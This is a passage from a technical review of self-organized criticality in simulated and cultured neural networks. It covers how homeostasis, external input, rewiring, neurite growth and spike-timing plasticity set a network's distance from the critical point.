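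These are the values that the branching process gives at a continuous transition. A network with depressing synapses can therefore match both exponents and the branching ratio without being near the kind of critical point that the theory of self-organized criticality describes. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to gradually raise and lower the coupling. At a discontinuous transition, the activity should jump, usually at a different coupling on the way up than on the way down.

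## Firing-rate homeostasis and the strength of external input

In a network that receives external input, homeostatic plasticity sets the distance to the critical point by holding the firing rate at a target, because the amount of input links the firing rate to the branching ratio. It does this even though it acts far more slowly than short-term depression and does not target the branching ratio directly.

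### From a target rate to a branching ratio

Suppose that A[t] of a network's N neurons fire in time step t, and that each of these spikes triggers m more in the next step on average. Causes outside the network also make each neuron fire at a rate h, which adds N·h·Δt spikes per step. The expected activity is then

A[t+1] = m·A[t] + N·h·Δt

If m is below 1, the activity settles where it no longer changes from one step to the next, at A = N·h·Δt / (1 − m). Dividing by N·Δt gives the firing rate per neuron:

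r = h / (1 − m)

The factor 1/(1 − m) is the susceptibility introduced earlier. Each external spike starts a cascade of 1/(1 − m) spikes on average, and these cascades together make up the firing rate.

If slow plasticity now holds r at a target r*, while the input h stays as it is, m has to take the value

m = 1 − h/r*

The autocorrelation time follows from τ = −Δt / ln m. For a target of 1 Hz and steps of 1 millisecond:

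| External input h | m | τ | Spikes per external spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.9 | 9.5 ms | 10 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.95 | 19.5 ms | 20 |
| 0.01 Hz | 0.99 | 99.5 ms | 100 |
| 0.005 Hz | 0.995 | 199.5 ms | 200 |
| 0.001 Hz | 0.999 | 1 s | 1,000 |

Halving the input halves the distance to the critical point and roughly doubles the autocorrelation time, because the network must produce the same number of spikes from half as many externally triggered ones. Doubling the target rate has the same effect. If h equals r*, m is zero and external input triggers every spike. If h exceeds r*, a purely excitatory network cannot lower its rate to the target.

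The simplified depression rule that Kinouchi and colleagues reviewed also fixes a firing rate, but the network settles slightly above the critical point because it has no external input. With input, the same kind of feedback makes the network settle below that point.

### The model and its regimes

Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics*, tested this relation in simulated networks of 10,000 excitatory neurons. A neuron that fires activates each neuron j it connects to with probability α_j, and external input makes every neuron fire independently at rate h. This input stands for signals from the senses and other brain areas, but also for spikes that a neuron produces spontaneously. The homeostatic rule is

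Δα_j = (r*·Δt − s_j)·Δt / τ_hp

where s_j is 1 if neuron j fires in that step and 0 otherwise, and τ_hp sets the speed of the homeostasis. With r* = 1 Hz and τ_hp = 1,000 seconds, every silent millisecond raises α_j by one billionth and every spike lowers it by about one millionth. Gains and losses cancel when the neuron fires once per thousand steps, or once a second. The rule is local, because it uses only the receiving neuron's own spikes, and it changes all of that neuron's incoming connections together, as synaptic scaling does.

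Zierenberg and colleagues tested three kinds of wiring. The simplest gave each neuron four random targets that changed at every step, which behaves much like a fully connected network. The second used fixed random connections. The third and most realistic imitated a culture dish, with neurons scattered over a 5 by 5 millimetre square and axons about 1.1 millimetres long that could connect only to neurons whose dendrites they crossed.

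With input equal to the target rate, neurons fired irregularly and independently. When the input was a tenth of the target rate, m was about 0.9, and at a hundredth it was about 0.99. Fluctuations lasted longer as the input fell. Near the lower end of this range, the distribution of avalanche sizes was close to a power law with exponent 3/2. With still weaker input, the network fell silent for long stretches and then burst, and the size distribution developed a bump at large sizes. The formula for m matched the simulations on all three kinds of wiring until the bursts began. In the bursting regime, the average m was above 1.

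Only the input differed between these regimes. Zierenberg and colleagues use this to explain why cultured neurons burst while the living cortex is continuously active, even though the neurons are similar and the recordings they compared had similar average firing rates. Cultures receive almost no input, whereas every area of a living brain receives it constantly. This could also explain why other groups have reported critical dynamics in the upper layers of the cortex but not in deeper ones, since layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals.

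### Why very weak input produces bursts

The formula m = 1 − h/r* assumes that m barely changes during a single fluctuation, so homeostasis has to be slower than the network's dynamics. Near the critical point, activity can stay above or below its average for a long time by chance. A rule that reacts within that time strengthens synapses during chance lulls and weakens them after chance surges. Small changes in m also have larger effects near the critical point. Raising m by 0.005 lengthens the autocorrelation time from 9.5 to 10 milliseconds at m = 0.9, but doubles it at m = 0.99.

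How slow is slow enough depends on the wiring. Each homeostatic step changes all of a neuron's incoming connections, so m changes faster than any single connection, by a factor equal to the average number of connections per neuron, k. The effective timescale is τ' = τ_hp / k. Zierenberg and colleagues show that the autocorrelation time cannot grow much beyond τ', and that bursting begins at about

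h/r* = Δt / τ'

In a fully connected network of 10,000 neurons, a τ_hp of 1,000 seconds gives a τ' of 0.1 seconds, and bursts appear once the input falls below about 1 per cent of the target rate. With 100 connections per neuron, τ' is 10 seconds and the threshold drops to 0.01 per cent, so the sparser network can come a hundred times closer to the critical point before bursts appear. These thresholds may not apply to real neurons. The factor k arises because the rule adds the same amount to every connection regardless of its strength, and a rule that changed connections in proportion to their strength would not have it.

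In the fully connected network, an input of 0.0001 Hz per neuron amounts to one external spike per second across the whole network. During silence, m rises by 0.01 per second and passes 1 without any visible effect. Even then, most external spikes trigger only small cascades. When a spike triggers a large cascade, much of the network fires repeatedly, and m drops by 0.01 for every spike per neuron until the burst dies out. Then m slowly rises again. Short-term depression produces the same sawtooth, but there the slow variable is a store of transmitter instead of a homeostatic factor.

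### Input as the control parameter

Homeostasis moves m towards 1 − h/r* from any starting value, so the network organizes itself, but it doesn't select the critical point. The ratio of input to target rate acts as a control parameter that the rule does not adjust, and m approaches 1 only as the input vanishes, by which time the bursts have begun. To keep such a network close to critical, someone has to choose the input, the target rate or the speed of homeostasis. Engineers have tuned a neuromorphic chip through its input.

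The review *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder* instead describes homeostasis as the mechanism that keeps networks near criticality despite varying input, on the grounds that extra input would otherwise push the branching ratio above 1. This is true of the ratio between the activity in one step and the activity in the step before, but that ratio includes the external spikes and averages about 1 in any network with a steady firing rate. It differs from m, the average number of spikes that one spike triggers within the network, which homeostasis has to change to keep the rate steady when the input changes. If the input rises from 0.01 to 0.1 Hz and the rate stays at 1 Hz, m falls from 0.99 to 0.9.

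Real synaptic scaling may not even respond to firing rates. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* describes cultures in which a drug blocked a major class of excitatory receptors while light pulses restored the neurons' usual bursts. Synapses strengthened because of the loss of transmission, not a loss of spikes. A rule based on a neuron's own spikes would then be wrong for this kind of scaling, but m would probably still depend on the external input h. If the synapses hold the firing that the network itself causes, m·r, at a constant value c, then r = h + m·r gives m = c/(c + h). With c = 1 Hz, m is 0.91 for an input of 0.1 Hz and 0.99 for an input of 0.01 Hz, almost the same values as before.

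### How much of cortical activity comes from outside

The relation can also be used in reverse to estimate input from recorded activity. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular*, fitted the driven branching process to spikes from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the visual cortex of cats and the hippocampus of rats. The median m was 0.98 for 4-millisecond bins, and autocorrelation times ranged from about 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds, which places the recordings in the reverberating regime described earlier.

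They then simulated the same process at the recorded firing rate, using the fitted m, m = 0 and m = 0.9999. The fitted model predicted the avalanche sizes better than the other two in 18 of 21 recordings. It overestimated the correlations between pairs of neurons in most of the monkey and rat recordings. Still, the match with avalanche sizes is a real test of the model, because m comes only from the timing of the pooled activity.

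If the model holds, the external share of all spikes is h/r = 1 − m, or about 2 per cent at the median. But this share depends on how long a spike is assumed to take to trigger the next one. The autocorrelation time comes from the data and does not depend on the time step, whereas m does, because 1 − m = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ). In the cat recording that Zierenberg and colleagues used, neurons fired at 7 Hz and τ was about 0.2 seconds, which gives:

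| Assumed time step | Share of spikes from outside | Input per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.5% | 0.035 Hz |
| 2 ms | 1% | 0.07 Hz |
| 4 ms | 2% | 0.14 Hz |

Zierenberg and colleagues estimate the external share at 2 per cent using a 4-millisecond time step, but their simulation of the same recording uses 1-millisecond steps and an input of 0.035 Hz. They consider steps of 1 to 4 milliseconds realistic, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. Comparisons between brain areas are safer if they use the same step for every area. In macaques, autocorrelation times rise from 50 milliseconds in lower cortical areas to 350 in higher ones. With 4-millisecond steps, the external share falls from about 8 per cent in the lower areas to 1 per cent in the higher ones, and shorter steps also give a roughly sevenfold difference.

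Reinhold and colleagues measured the external share more directly. They silenced the thalamus in awake mice and found that activity in layer 4 of the visual cortex died out with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. They concluded that the cortex itself supplied 72 per cent of the excitation there. The formula also gives 72 per cent with a step of 4 milliseconds, which Wilting and Priesemann count as perfect agreement, but it gives 92 per cent with a step of 1 millisecond. The experiment therefore supports the formula and the 4-millisecond step only in combination.

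Changing input is another possible source of error. Priesemann and Shriki (2018), in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, calculated that unconnected neurons sharing a slowly varying drive can produce approximate power laws with cutoffs like those in experiments. Such a drive would also lengthen the correlations from which τ is estimated. Wilting and Priesemann reply that the cats saw no stimulus, that most recordings passed their tests for drifting input, and that m varied no more between 5-second windows than it did in a model with constant input.

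On one view, the reverberating regime is the cortex's target state, not a failed attempt to reach criticality. It amplifies small inputs but keeps some distance from the instability of seizures, and a small change in m alters how long the network retains an input. These advantages are plausible, but the homeostatic model explains the regime without them. Any network that keeps its firing rate steady and receives about 1 per cent of its spikes from outside will end up in this regime. The model also predicts that a cortical area will move closer to the critical point when it loses input, which visual deprivation experiments can test.

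### Stimulating cultured neurons

Zierenberg and colleagues predicted that if stimulation made every neuron in a culture fire an additional 0.01 spikes per second, or one every 100 seconds, the bursts should disappear and the activity should come to resemble that of a living cortex. The stimulation would have to be weak, cover the whole culture, and last long enough for homeostasis to weaken the synapses. If homeostasis is the mechanism, the bursts should fade gradually and take time to return once the stimulation ends.

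*Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* reports that electrical pulses distributed over many electrodes stopped bursts completely for as long as the stimulation lasted. *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* describes a related method in which ten electrodes each deliver about one pulse per second, and a controller adjusts the voltage to hold the culture at a target firing rate r. Homeostasis would instead hold r by changing the synapses. In a culture of 50,000 neurons, the predicted dose is 500 extra spikes per second, which the ten electrodes' combined ten pulses per second would match if each pulse made about 50 neurons fire. But these results do not show that the synapses changed, because the input could have broken up the bursts directly.

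Yamamoto, Spitzner and colleagues (2022), a group that included Zierenberg and Priesemann, ran the closest test in *Modular architecture facilitates noise-driven control of synchrony in neuronal networks*. They grew small networks of rat neurons on patterned glass and used random flashes of light to make ten neurons fire, each about once a second, for ten minutes. In cultures with four sparsely connected modules, the median share of neurons taking part in a burst fell by 54 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when the modules had more connections and 25 per cent when the neurons formed a single square. Network-wide bursting returned after the stimulation stopped.

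This supports the idea that scattered input breaks up bursts, but not the proposed mechanism. Ten minutes is very short for homeostatic plasticity, and Yamamoto and colleagues explain the effect by short-term depression. In their simulations, the added input continually used up transmitter, so synapses recovered to only about 60 per cent of their full store between bursts, compared with 80 per cent without it. Bursts then often failed to spread between modules. The stimulation was also much stronger than the predicted dose, at least for the neurons that received it.

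Other ways of exciting a culture have had different effects. When Yamamoto and colleagues raised the potassium concentration, which makes all the neurons more excitable, bursts became more frequent and still involved the whole network. *Optogenetic stimulation effectively enhances intrinsically generated network synchrony* found that even mild light stimulation of hippocampal cultures made bursts more frequent and neurons more synchronized. Neither experiment matches the model's conditions. Potassium changes how strongly neurons respond to each other as well as how often they fire on their own. Light that reaches many neurons at once can synchronize them, whereas the model assumes that external spikes arrive independently.

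Longer experiments give some evidence of slow adaptation. In *Long-term optical stimulation of channelrhodopsin-expressing neurons to study network plasticity*, 48 hours of repeated strong light stimulation raised peak firing about ninefold, but the response declined in the last 12 hours. A slow homeostatic rule would produce this decline, but so could fatigue or damage. In *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated*, Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues (2018) stimulated cultures with a mixture of the brain chemicals that promote wakefulness. Afterwards, bursts lasted longer and came at shorter intervals, and the effect grew with the dose. If the mixture had raised the firing rate, firing-rate homeostasis would have weakened the synapses and made bursts rarer at first, so this rebound probably involves a different kind of homeostasis.

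A convincing test would apply weak, independent stimulation for days and measure synaptic strength or the branching ratio before, during and after stimulation. Measuring firing rates alone would not be enough. *Reorganization of Burst Initiation Zones as a Signature of Stimulation-Induced Plasticity* found that brief electrical stimulation can lastingly change where bursts begin while the overall firing rate stays the same.

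### Regulating spontaneous firing as well

In the Zierenberg model, the input is fixed and only the coupling adapts. Hsu and Beggs had earlier proposed a rule that adjusts both. According to Kinouchi and colleagues, their model describes activity at the electrodes of a recording array. The activity at electrode i is the sum of a spontaneous part, H_i, and the contributions that arrive from other active electrodes with probabilities P_ij. Both change whenever the recent firing rate ⟨s_i⟩ differs from its target s₀:

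H_i[t+1] = H_i[t]·exp[−k_S·(⟨s_i⟩ − s₀)]

P_ij[t+1] = P_ij[t]·exp[−k_P·(⟨s_i⟩ − s₀)]

In Hsu and Beggs's model, an electrode that is too quiet gets more spontaneous activity and stronger incoming connections, and one that is too active gets less spontaneous activity and weaker connections. The constants k_S and k_P set how fast the spontaneous activity and the connections adapt, respectively. Hsu and Beggs found that the network kept its target rate and reached a branching ratio of 1 when k_S was about half of k_P.

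Even though the network now sets its own spontaneous firing, the final m seems to depend on the starting values of H and P as well as on the ratio of the two constants. Both equations respond to the same error, so they fix how H and P change relative to each other but not their final values. With k_S at half of k_P, H stays proportional to the square root of P. Substituting H for h in r = h/(1 − m) then gives the final m. A network that starts at m = 0.5 ends at about 0.87 if its spontaneous firing starts at a tenth of the target rate, and at 0.99 if it starts at a hundredth. These estimates ignore fluctuations and the upper limit on the probabilities.

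A later version by Hsu and co-authors adds a target for the coupling by pushing the summed strength of each electrode's incoming connections towards 1. It also includes Hebbian learning and makes long connections harder to maintain. The coupling target uses only information local to each electrode, so it is less demanding than one that requires information about the whole network. But the designer has now written the critical value into the rule, and the firing-rate and coupling targets are hard to satisfy together. Because r = h/(1 − m), a network with a finite firing rate can approach m = 1 only if its spontaneous firing almost disappears.

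## Simulations of rewiring and spike-timing plasticity

The rules described so far adjust the strength of existing connections. A network can also change which neurons connect to which, or change each synapse according to the order in which its two neurons fire. Both approaches have brought simulated networks close to a transition, but often not the one between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself.

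### How a single node can locate a transition

Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000), in *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, simulated a network of N nodes, each in state +1 or −1. Links run in one direction and have a weight of +1 or −1. At every step, each node adds up the weighted states of the nodes that link to it and takes the sign of the sum as its new state. The rewiring works as follows:

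1. Start from random states and update the network until it repeats an earlier state, which means that it has entered a cycle.
2. Pick a node at random and check whether its state changed during the cycle.
3. If the state stayed constant, give the node a new incoming link from a random node. If it changed, remove one of the node's incoming links.
4. Reverse the sign of one random link, as a source of noise, and start again.

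Networks of 1,024 nodes settled at an average of 2.55 incoming links per node, whether they started with 1.5 or 3. The critical value for an infinite network is 2. The excess over 2 shrank with the number of nodes N, roughly as 12.4·N^(−0.47), so a network would need about 28,000 nodes to bring it down to 0.1.

The rule works because each node's behaviour is a sample of a global quantity, the fraction of nodes frozen in one state. In a random network, this fraction falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of links increases, and the fall is steeper in larger networks. If the fraction is C, a randomly chosen node gains a link with probability C and loses one with probability 1 − C. The average number of links therefore stops changing at C = 1/2, in the middle of the transition. *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) describes the dynamics as making information about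 the whole network's wiring available at every node.

The argument gives the correct direction and large-network limit, but not the exact value. According to Bornholdt and Rohlf's fit, random networks of 1,024 nodes reach C = 1/2 at about 2.31 links per node, less than the 2.55 they measured in rewired networks. Rewired networks may differ from random ones, and they also cut off long cycles, which they say may have raised the measured value.

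This is a transition between order and chaos. The effects of changing one node's state die out below two links per node, while above two they spread and the cycles become exponentially longer as the network grows. The average number of nodes that change in the next step when one node is flipped is the counterpart of the branching ratio. Rybarsch and Bornholdt (2013), in *Self-organized criticality in neural network models*, studied a version with silent and active nodes instead of −1 and +1. In an infinite network of this kind, activity also dies out below two links per node and persists above two, so the two transitions coincide, though they need not in other networks.

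Bornholdt and Rohlf's rule requires a node to remember its behaviour over a whole cycle. Droste, Do and Gross (2012), in *Analytical investigation of self-organized criticality in neural networks*, found that a network can do without this memory. Their neurons are resting, firing or refractory, meaning temporarily unable to fire. New links form at a constant rate g, and a firing neuron loses incoming links at rate l. If F is the fraction of neurons that are firing, the average number of links k changes as

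dk/dt = g − l·F

and settles when F = g/l. A resting neuron reveals nothing about the state of the network, because resting neurons exist on both sides of the transition. A firing neuron indicates that the network is on the active side. The network should therefore add links slowly and remove them quickly once neurons fire.

How close the network gets to the critical point depends on the ratio g/l. For one set of rates, the critical value is 2.21 links per neuron. Droste and colleagues' solution gives 2.35 at g/l = 0.01, which is about 6 per cent higher, and the excess falls to about 0.1 per cent at g/l = 0.0001. Rewiring must also be much slower than firing. As with slow recovery in short-term depression, the network reaches the critical point only in a limit that no real network attains.

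### Rewiring by correlation and firing order

Bornholdt and Röhl adapted the idea to neurons on a square lattice, where each neuron can receive links only from its eight neighbours. As Rybarsch and Bornholdt describe it, the rule adds a link between two neighbours if their states are strongly correlated or anticorrelated, and otherwise removes any link between them. Frozen neighbours are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, so an ordered network gains links, while a chaotic one loses them. In the limit of a large network, the average number of links per neuron settled at 2.24. The choice of correlation threshold had little effect because most correlations were either very high or very low. Cycle lengths grew much more slowly with network size than in a chaotic network, which is better evidence of a near-critical state than a stable number of links.

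Rybarsch and Bornholdt point out that two neurons that never fire in this model are both always at −1, so the rule treats them as perfectly correlated and connects them. Switching to states of 0 and 1 solves this problem. But almost all pairs in a large random network are unconnected, so the rule would mostly add links if it chose pairs at random. Their revised rule instead selects one neuron every 200 steps and tests whether adding or removing an incoming link would increase the average correlation between its inputs and its own state one step later. They consider this biologically plausible because it uses only local information. However, the simulation runs the test on separate copies of the whole network, whereas a real neuron would have to try the changes one after another.

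They report that, without parameter tuning, the revised network produces avalanches similar to those in experiments. *Avalanches in Self-Organized Critical Neural Networks* (2014) also reports a match between the early spin model and recordings of cortical activity. Such matches are weak evidence for the mechanism because, as their 2013 review notes, networks with very different rules tend to fall into the same few universality classes.

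Meisel and Gross's model, from *Adaptive self-organization in a realistic neural network model* (2009), uses integrate-and-fire neurons and takes firing order into account. According to Rybarsch and Bornholdt, it combines activity-dependent plasticity with STDP and is linked to a transition in synchrony. After self-organization, quantities such as synaptic weights and correlations followed power laws, but Meisel and Gross did not specifically examine avalanches. Zeraati and colleagues treat power-law weights and power-law avalanches as signs of two different kinds of critical point, so this model does not show that STDP produces critical avalanches.

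### Growing neurites

Young neurons tend to extend their neurites, the fibres that become axons and dendrites, when they are quiet and retract them when they are very active. Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues (2018), in *Growing Critical*, represent each neuron's neurites as a disc. Two neurons are connected if their discs overlap, with a strength proportional to the area of the overlap. The radius R changes as

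dR/dt = K·[1 − (1/f_sat)·Σ δ(t − t_spike)]

A neuron's radius grows at speed K between spikes and shrinks by K/f_sat at every spike, so on average it stays constant when the neuron fires at the target rate f_sat. Kinouchi and colleagues note that this is close to their simplified rule for synapses, in which a constant gain offsets a loss at each spike. But the radius grows much more slowly. In the simulations, a silent neuron would need about 12 days to extend its radius by the width of the square containing all the neurons.

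Each neuron also fires spontaneously at a low rate f₀, which starts the avalanches. Once every neuron has reached its target rate, the branching ratio is

m = 1 − f₀/f_sat

This is the relation that Zierenberg and colleagues found for synaptic scaling, with spontaneous firing as the input. The network therefore approaches the critical point only if the target rate is far above the spontaneous rate. Kalle Kossio and colleagues compared two target rates at f₀ = 0.01 Hz. Their formula for the size distribution also gives the cutoff, the size beyond which avalanches become exponentially rare:

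| Target rate | m | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 0.995 | About 80,000 spikes |
| 0.04 Hz | 0.75 | About 27 spikes |

At 2 Hz, avalanche sizes had the familiar exponent of 3/2 over a wide range, and the durations of long avalanches had an exponent of 2. But the cutoff depends only on m, not on the number of neurons, so the network fails the finite-size test for criticality and is slightly subcritical. Statistical tests on the simulated avalanches also ruled out a pure power law, as Kalle Kossio and colleagues expected.

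The growth model passes the switch-off test that Zeraati and colleagues propose. When Kalle Kossio and colleagues stopped growth in the steady state, the avalanche statistics stayed the same. This is stronger evidence of self-organization than most depression models provide, although the ratio of the two rates still determines how close the network gets to criticality.

The result also requires the effects of incoming spikes to add up almost linearly. A refractory period, during which a neuron cannot fire after a spike, violates this condition. With a refractory period of 10 milliseconds, which matched the decay time of a spike's effect, small and medium avalanches kept nearly the same distribution, but there were too many large ones. With 40 milliseconds, little of the original distribution remained. Starburst amacrine cells have long refractory periods and reportedly generate critical avalanches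 in the developing retina. Kalle Kossio and colleagues therefore predict that more precise recordings of these cells will show such deviations.

Tetzlaff and co-workers had earlier based a growth model on their recordings of maturing cell cultures. As Zeraati and colleagues describe it, each neuron has separate fields for its dendrites and its axon. When activity is above the target, dendrites shrink and axons grow. All neurons start as excitatory, and 20 per cent become inhibitory partway through, imitating a change in the transmitter GABA during development. The final avalanche sizes follow a power law. However, Kalle Kossio and colleagues note that this kind of growth leads to criticality on the added condition that a certain fraction of neurons becomes inhibitory.

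### What spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes

STDP looks less suited to self-organization than growth does, because it has no target firing rate. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus that of the sending neuron's. In a common version, a synapse of strength w changes by

Δw = A₊·(w_max − w)·e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋·w·e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt ≤ 0

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the changes shrink as the interval between spikes grows. The factors w_max − w and w are soft bounds, which make the changes smaller as the weight approaches its maximum or zero. With hard bounds, changes keep their full size until the weight reaches a limit.

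In *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity with axonal delay tunes networks of Izhikevich neurons*, Khoshkhou and Montakhab (2019) set A₊ and A₋ to 0.05, both time constants to 20 milliseconds and w_max to 0.6. A synapse of strength 0.3 gains 0.009 if the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sending one, and loses the same amount if it fires 10 milliseconds before. The two changes cancel at this strength, half the maximum, but the gain would exceed the loss in a weaker synapse and fall short of it in a stronger one.

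The average strength in their networks settled at about 0.3, with or without inhibition or a transmission delay. But some of these networks were almost fully synchronized and others barely synchronized. STDP thus brought the average strength to a value that depended on the rule's bounds, but something else determined the collective behaviour.

### The shifted window

Khoshkhou and Montakhab's model relies mainly on the axonal delay, the time a spike takes to reach the receiving neuron. They shifted the boundary between strengthening and weakening from Δt = 0 to each synapse's delay. The synapse then strengthens only if the receiving neuron fires after the spike has arrived. Two neurons that fire simultaneously weaken their connections in both directions, which counteracts synchrony.

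Khoshkhou and Montakhab simulated up to 1,000 neurons, mostly about 500, driven by a constant current. They measured synchrony on a scale from 0.5, for unsynchronized firing, to 1. Without delays, it settled at 0.88 in excitatory networks and 0.75 with inhibition. With delays averaging 10 milliseconds, it fell to 0.509 and 0.503, close to the point where synchrony appears. Each type of network reached its final value from different starting strengths. Changing the average delay moved the network to either side:

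| Average delay | Average ratio of successive activity | Avalanche sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 1.1 | Bump at large sizes |
| 10 ms | About 1 | Power law with exponent 1.4 and a cutoff that grows with the network |
| 14 ms | 0.93 | Cutoff that stops growing in larger networks |

The growing cutoff is good evidence of criticality, but the average delay acts as a control parameter that STDP does not adjust. Khoshkhou and Montakhab call 10 milliseconds physiologically plausible, but nothing in the model explains why a network should have that delay instead of 8 or 14 milliseconds.

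The transition also differs from that of a branching process, because the neurons fire continuously on both sides of it and only their synchrony changes. With no silence between avalanches, Khoshkhou and Montakhab defined an avalanche as a period in which total activity stayed above its average. Zeraati and colleagues warn that such a threshold can itself produce the observed distributions and exponents.

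### Modular wiring

Rubinov, Sporns and colleagues (2011) combined STDP with different wiring patterns in *Neurobiologically Realistic Determinants of Self-Organized Criticality in Networks of Spiking Neurons*. Their networks had 128 densely connected modules of 100 neurons each. The synapses stayed in place during each simulation while STDP changed their strengths. They counted "module spikes" rather than individual spikes. A module spike is a moment when more neurons in a module fired together than in shuffled data.

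Avalanches stayed small when the modules had no connections between them, and the modules fired in global synchrony when connections ran randomly throughout the network. If all pairs of modules were equally likely to connect, power-law avalanches appeared only in a narrow range between these extremes, so the experimenters had to choose the ratio of connections between modules to connections within them.

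A hierarchy of modules widened this range. Rubinov and colleagues nested the modules in seven levels and made connections sparser between more distant groups, as in a brain that minimizes long-range wiring. When connection density fell as a power law at a suitable rate, both avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws over a broad range of wiring. Too many long connections narrowed the range again, and a network with too few could not produce large avalanches. Rubinov and colleagues conclude that the critical regime needs no fine tuning, but Zeraati and colleagues emphasize that STDP works in this model only at a particular ratio of connections. The hierarchical results support a weaker version of that objection, since the ratio can vary but the designer still has to choose a suitable hierarchy.

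Zeraati and colleagues note that a wide range of power laws may instead correspond to a Griffiths phase, a region in which an irregular network shows critical-like behaviour over many values of the control parameter. A network in this region would need less precise tuning, but its power laws could not be used to locate a single critical point.

Switching off STDP, which froze the weights, left the firing rate of single neurons unchanged, but module spikes almost disappeared and all the networks became strongly subcritical. The same happened when each weight kept changing but took random values from the same distribution. In the intact model, connections within a module strengthened during module spikes and weakened between these spikes, and these fluctuations kept the module's neurons firing together. STDP was therefore part of the ongoing dynamics, as short-term depression is, and had not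 tuned the network to a critical state that would last without it.

Rubinov and colleagues simulated only 128 modules, so most avalanches spanned about two orders of magnitude in size. They compared the power law with an exponential distribution but not with a lognormal one. They also set learning rates and synaptic responses well above realistic values. When they doubled the size of the modules, they could halve both, which suggests that larger networks might not need such extreme values.

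Neither STDP model shows that STDP alone can find a critical point, because Khoshkhou and Montakhab had to match the window to the delay and choose an average delay near 10 milliseconds, and Rubinov and colleagues had to choose the wiring. Zeraati and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature. *Synaptic Plasticity Enables Adaptive Self-Tuning Critical Networks* (Stepp, Plenz and Srinivasa, 2015) reports criticality in a network of 10,000 spiking neurons with both short-term and long-term plasticity. *Self-organization using synaptic plasticity* (Gómez, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2008) instead mathematically derives a local rule to bring a network to the transition between irregular, noise-driven firing and regular, self-sustained firing.

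### Two transitions at once

Networks can thus organize themselves towards the onset of activity, chaos or synchrony. Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki (2025), in *Self-organization to multicriticality*, asked whether a network can reach two transitions at the same time. They simulated 50 oscillators, based on simplified equations for a nerve cell, coupled by weighted links in a random network. The nodes begin to oscillate at one transition, and their average states begin to differ at the other, which creates a pattern across the network.

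Each transition had its own pair of local rules. For oscillations, each node slowly strengthened its stronger links and weakened them again if its oscillations became too large. For patterns, each node slowly weakened its weaker links and strengthened them again if its average state differed too much from its neighbours' states. The network first reached the onset of oscillations, then stayed there while its links continued to change, until it also reached the onset of patterns.

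Sormunen and colleagues then stopped the adaptation at several moments, copied the network and slightly raised or lowered the copies' link weights. The oscillations and patterns appeared or vanished at the expected points. This tests criticality more directly than fitting power laws does.

Sormunen and colleagues call the phenomenon robust and expect it to be widespread. However, the network had to start on the supercritical side of both transitions, and some networks failed to reach the second transition within the simulated time. They also chose each rule and its detection threshold to suit a known transition. They did not intend the model to be biologically realistic, so it shows that multicriticality is possible in an adaptive network, but not whether it occurs in brains.

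### Distance from the critical point and the exponents

Even if plasticity brings a network to a critical point, it may not determine the avalanche statistics there. Zúñiga-Galindo (2026) argues in *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* that self-organizing mechanisms such as synaptic depression set the distance from the critical point, while the architecture sets the exponents.

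His theory places neurons at the ends of a branching tree, where two neurons are close if their branches join at a low level. The avalanche-size exponent depends on how quickly the coupling weakens with each level up the tree. It takes its mean-field value of 3/2 if the coupling weakens slowly, and is smaller if the coupling weakens quickly. In the simplest case, a one-dimensional tree that splits in two at every level, the boundary between these regimes lies where each level contributes about 71 per cent as much total coupling as the level below. Depression can weaken all of these connections together without changing that percentage.

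In simulations of spiking neurons on a tree, the exponent changed as predicted. Zúñiga-Galindo presents the work as a first step, and the full calculation for fast-weakening coupling remains to be done. The claim rests on theory and simulation, without an experimental test.

The earlier modular simulations are not an independent test either. Rubinov and colleagues also found that the exponent depended on the wiring, but it fell as they added long-range connections, whereas Zúñiga-Galindo predicts a lower exponent when distant coupling is weaker. The two findings are hard to compare because the added connections also moved Rubinov's networks towards the supercritical regime, and because their avalanches consisted of module spikes. A direct test would vary the hierarchy of connections while keeping the network at its critical point, and measure whether the exponent changed.

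## Simulations of excitation, inhibition and criticality

Inhibition plays a minor part in most of the models so far, but it is central to another account of cortical activity. Neurons in the cortex fire at irregular intervals, and pairs of them are almost uncorrelated, a pattern theorists call the asynchronous irregular state. The usual explanation is that each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel. Its membrane potential stays just below the threshold, and it fires only when excitation briefly outweighs inhibition by enough to cross it. Activity in a critical network, by contrast, stays correlated across many neurons and over long times, but both accounts rely on balanced excitation and inhibition, as Li and Shew point out in *Tuning network dynamics from criticality to an asynchronous state* (2020).

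### Three meanings of balance

"Balance" can refer to the numbers of neurons, the strengths of synapses or the currents that a neuron receives. The cortex has about four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one. If both kinds fire equally often, inhibitory synapses must be about four times as strong as excitatory ones for their inputs to cancel on average. Even then, the currents cancel at every moment only if inhibition closely follows excitation.

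Girardi-Schappo, Brochini and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic balance due to homeostatically self-organized quasi-critical dynamics*, studied a fully connected network in which these meanings come apart. An excitatory spike raises the potential of every other neuron by J/N, and an inhibitory spike lowers it by gJ/N, so g is the ratio of synaptic strengths. If p and q are the fractions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and ρ is the fraction firing in a time step, the net current into a neuron is

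ΔI = (p − qg)·J·ρ

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this is zero at g = 4. Above the threshold, a neuron's probability of firing rises with slope Γ. If external input holds the neurons exactly at the threshold, one spike triggers on average

m = Γ·J·(p − qg)

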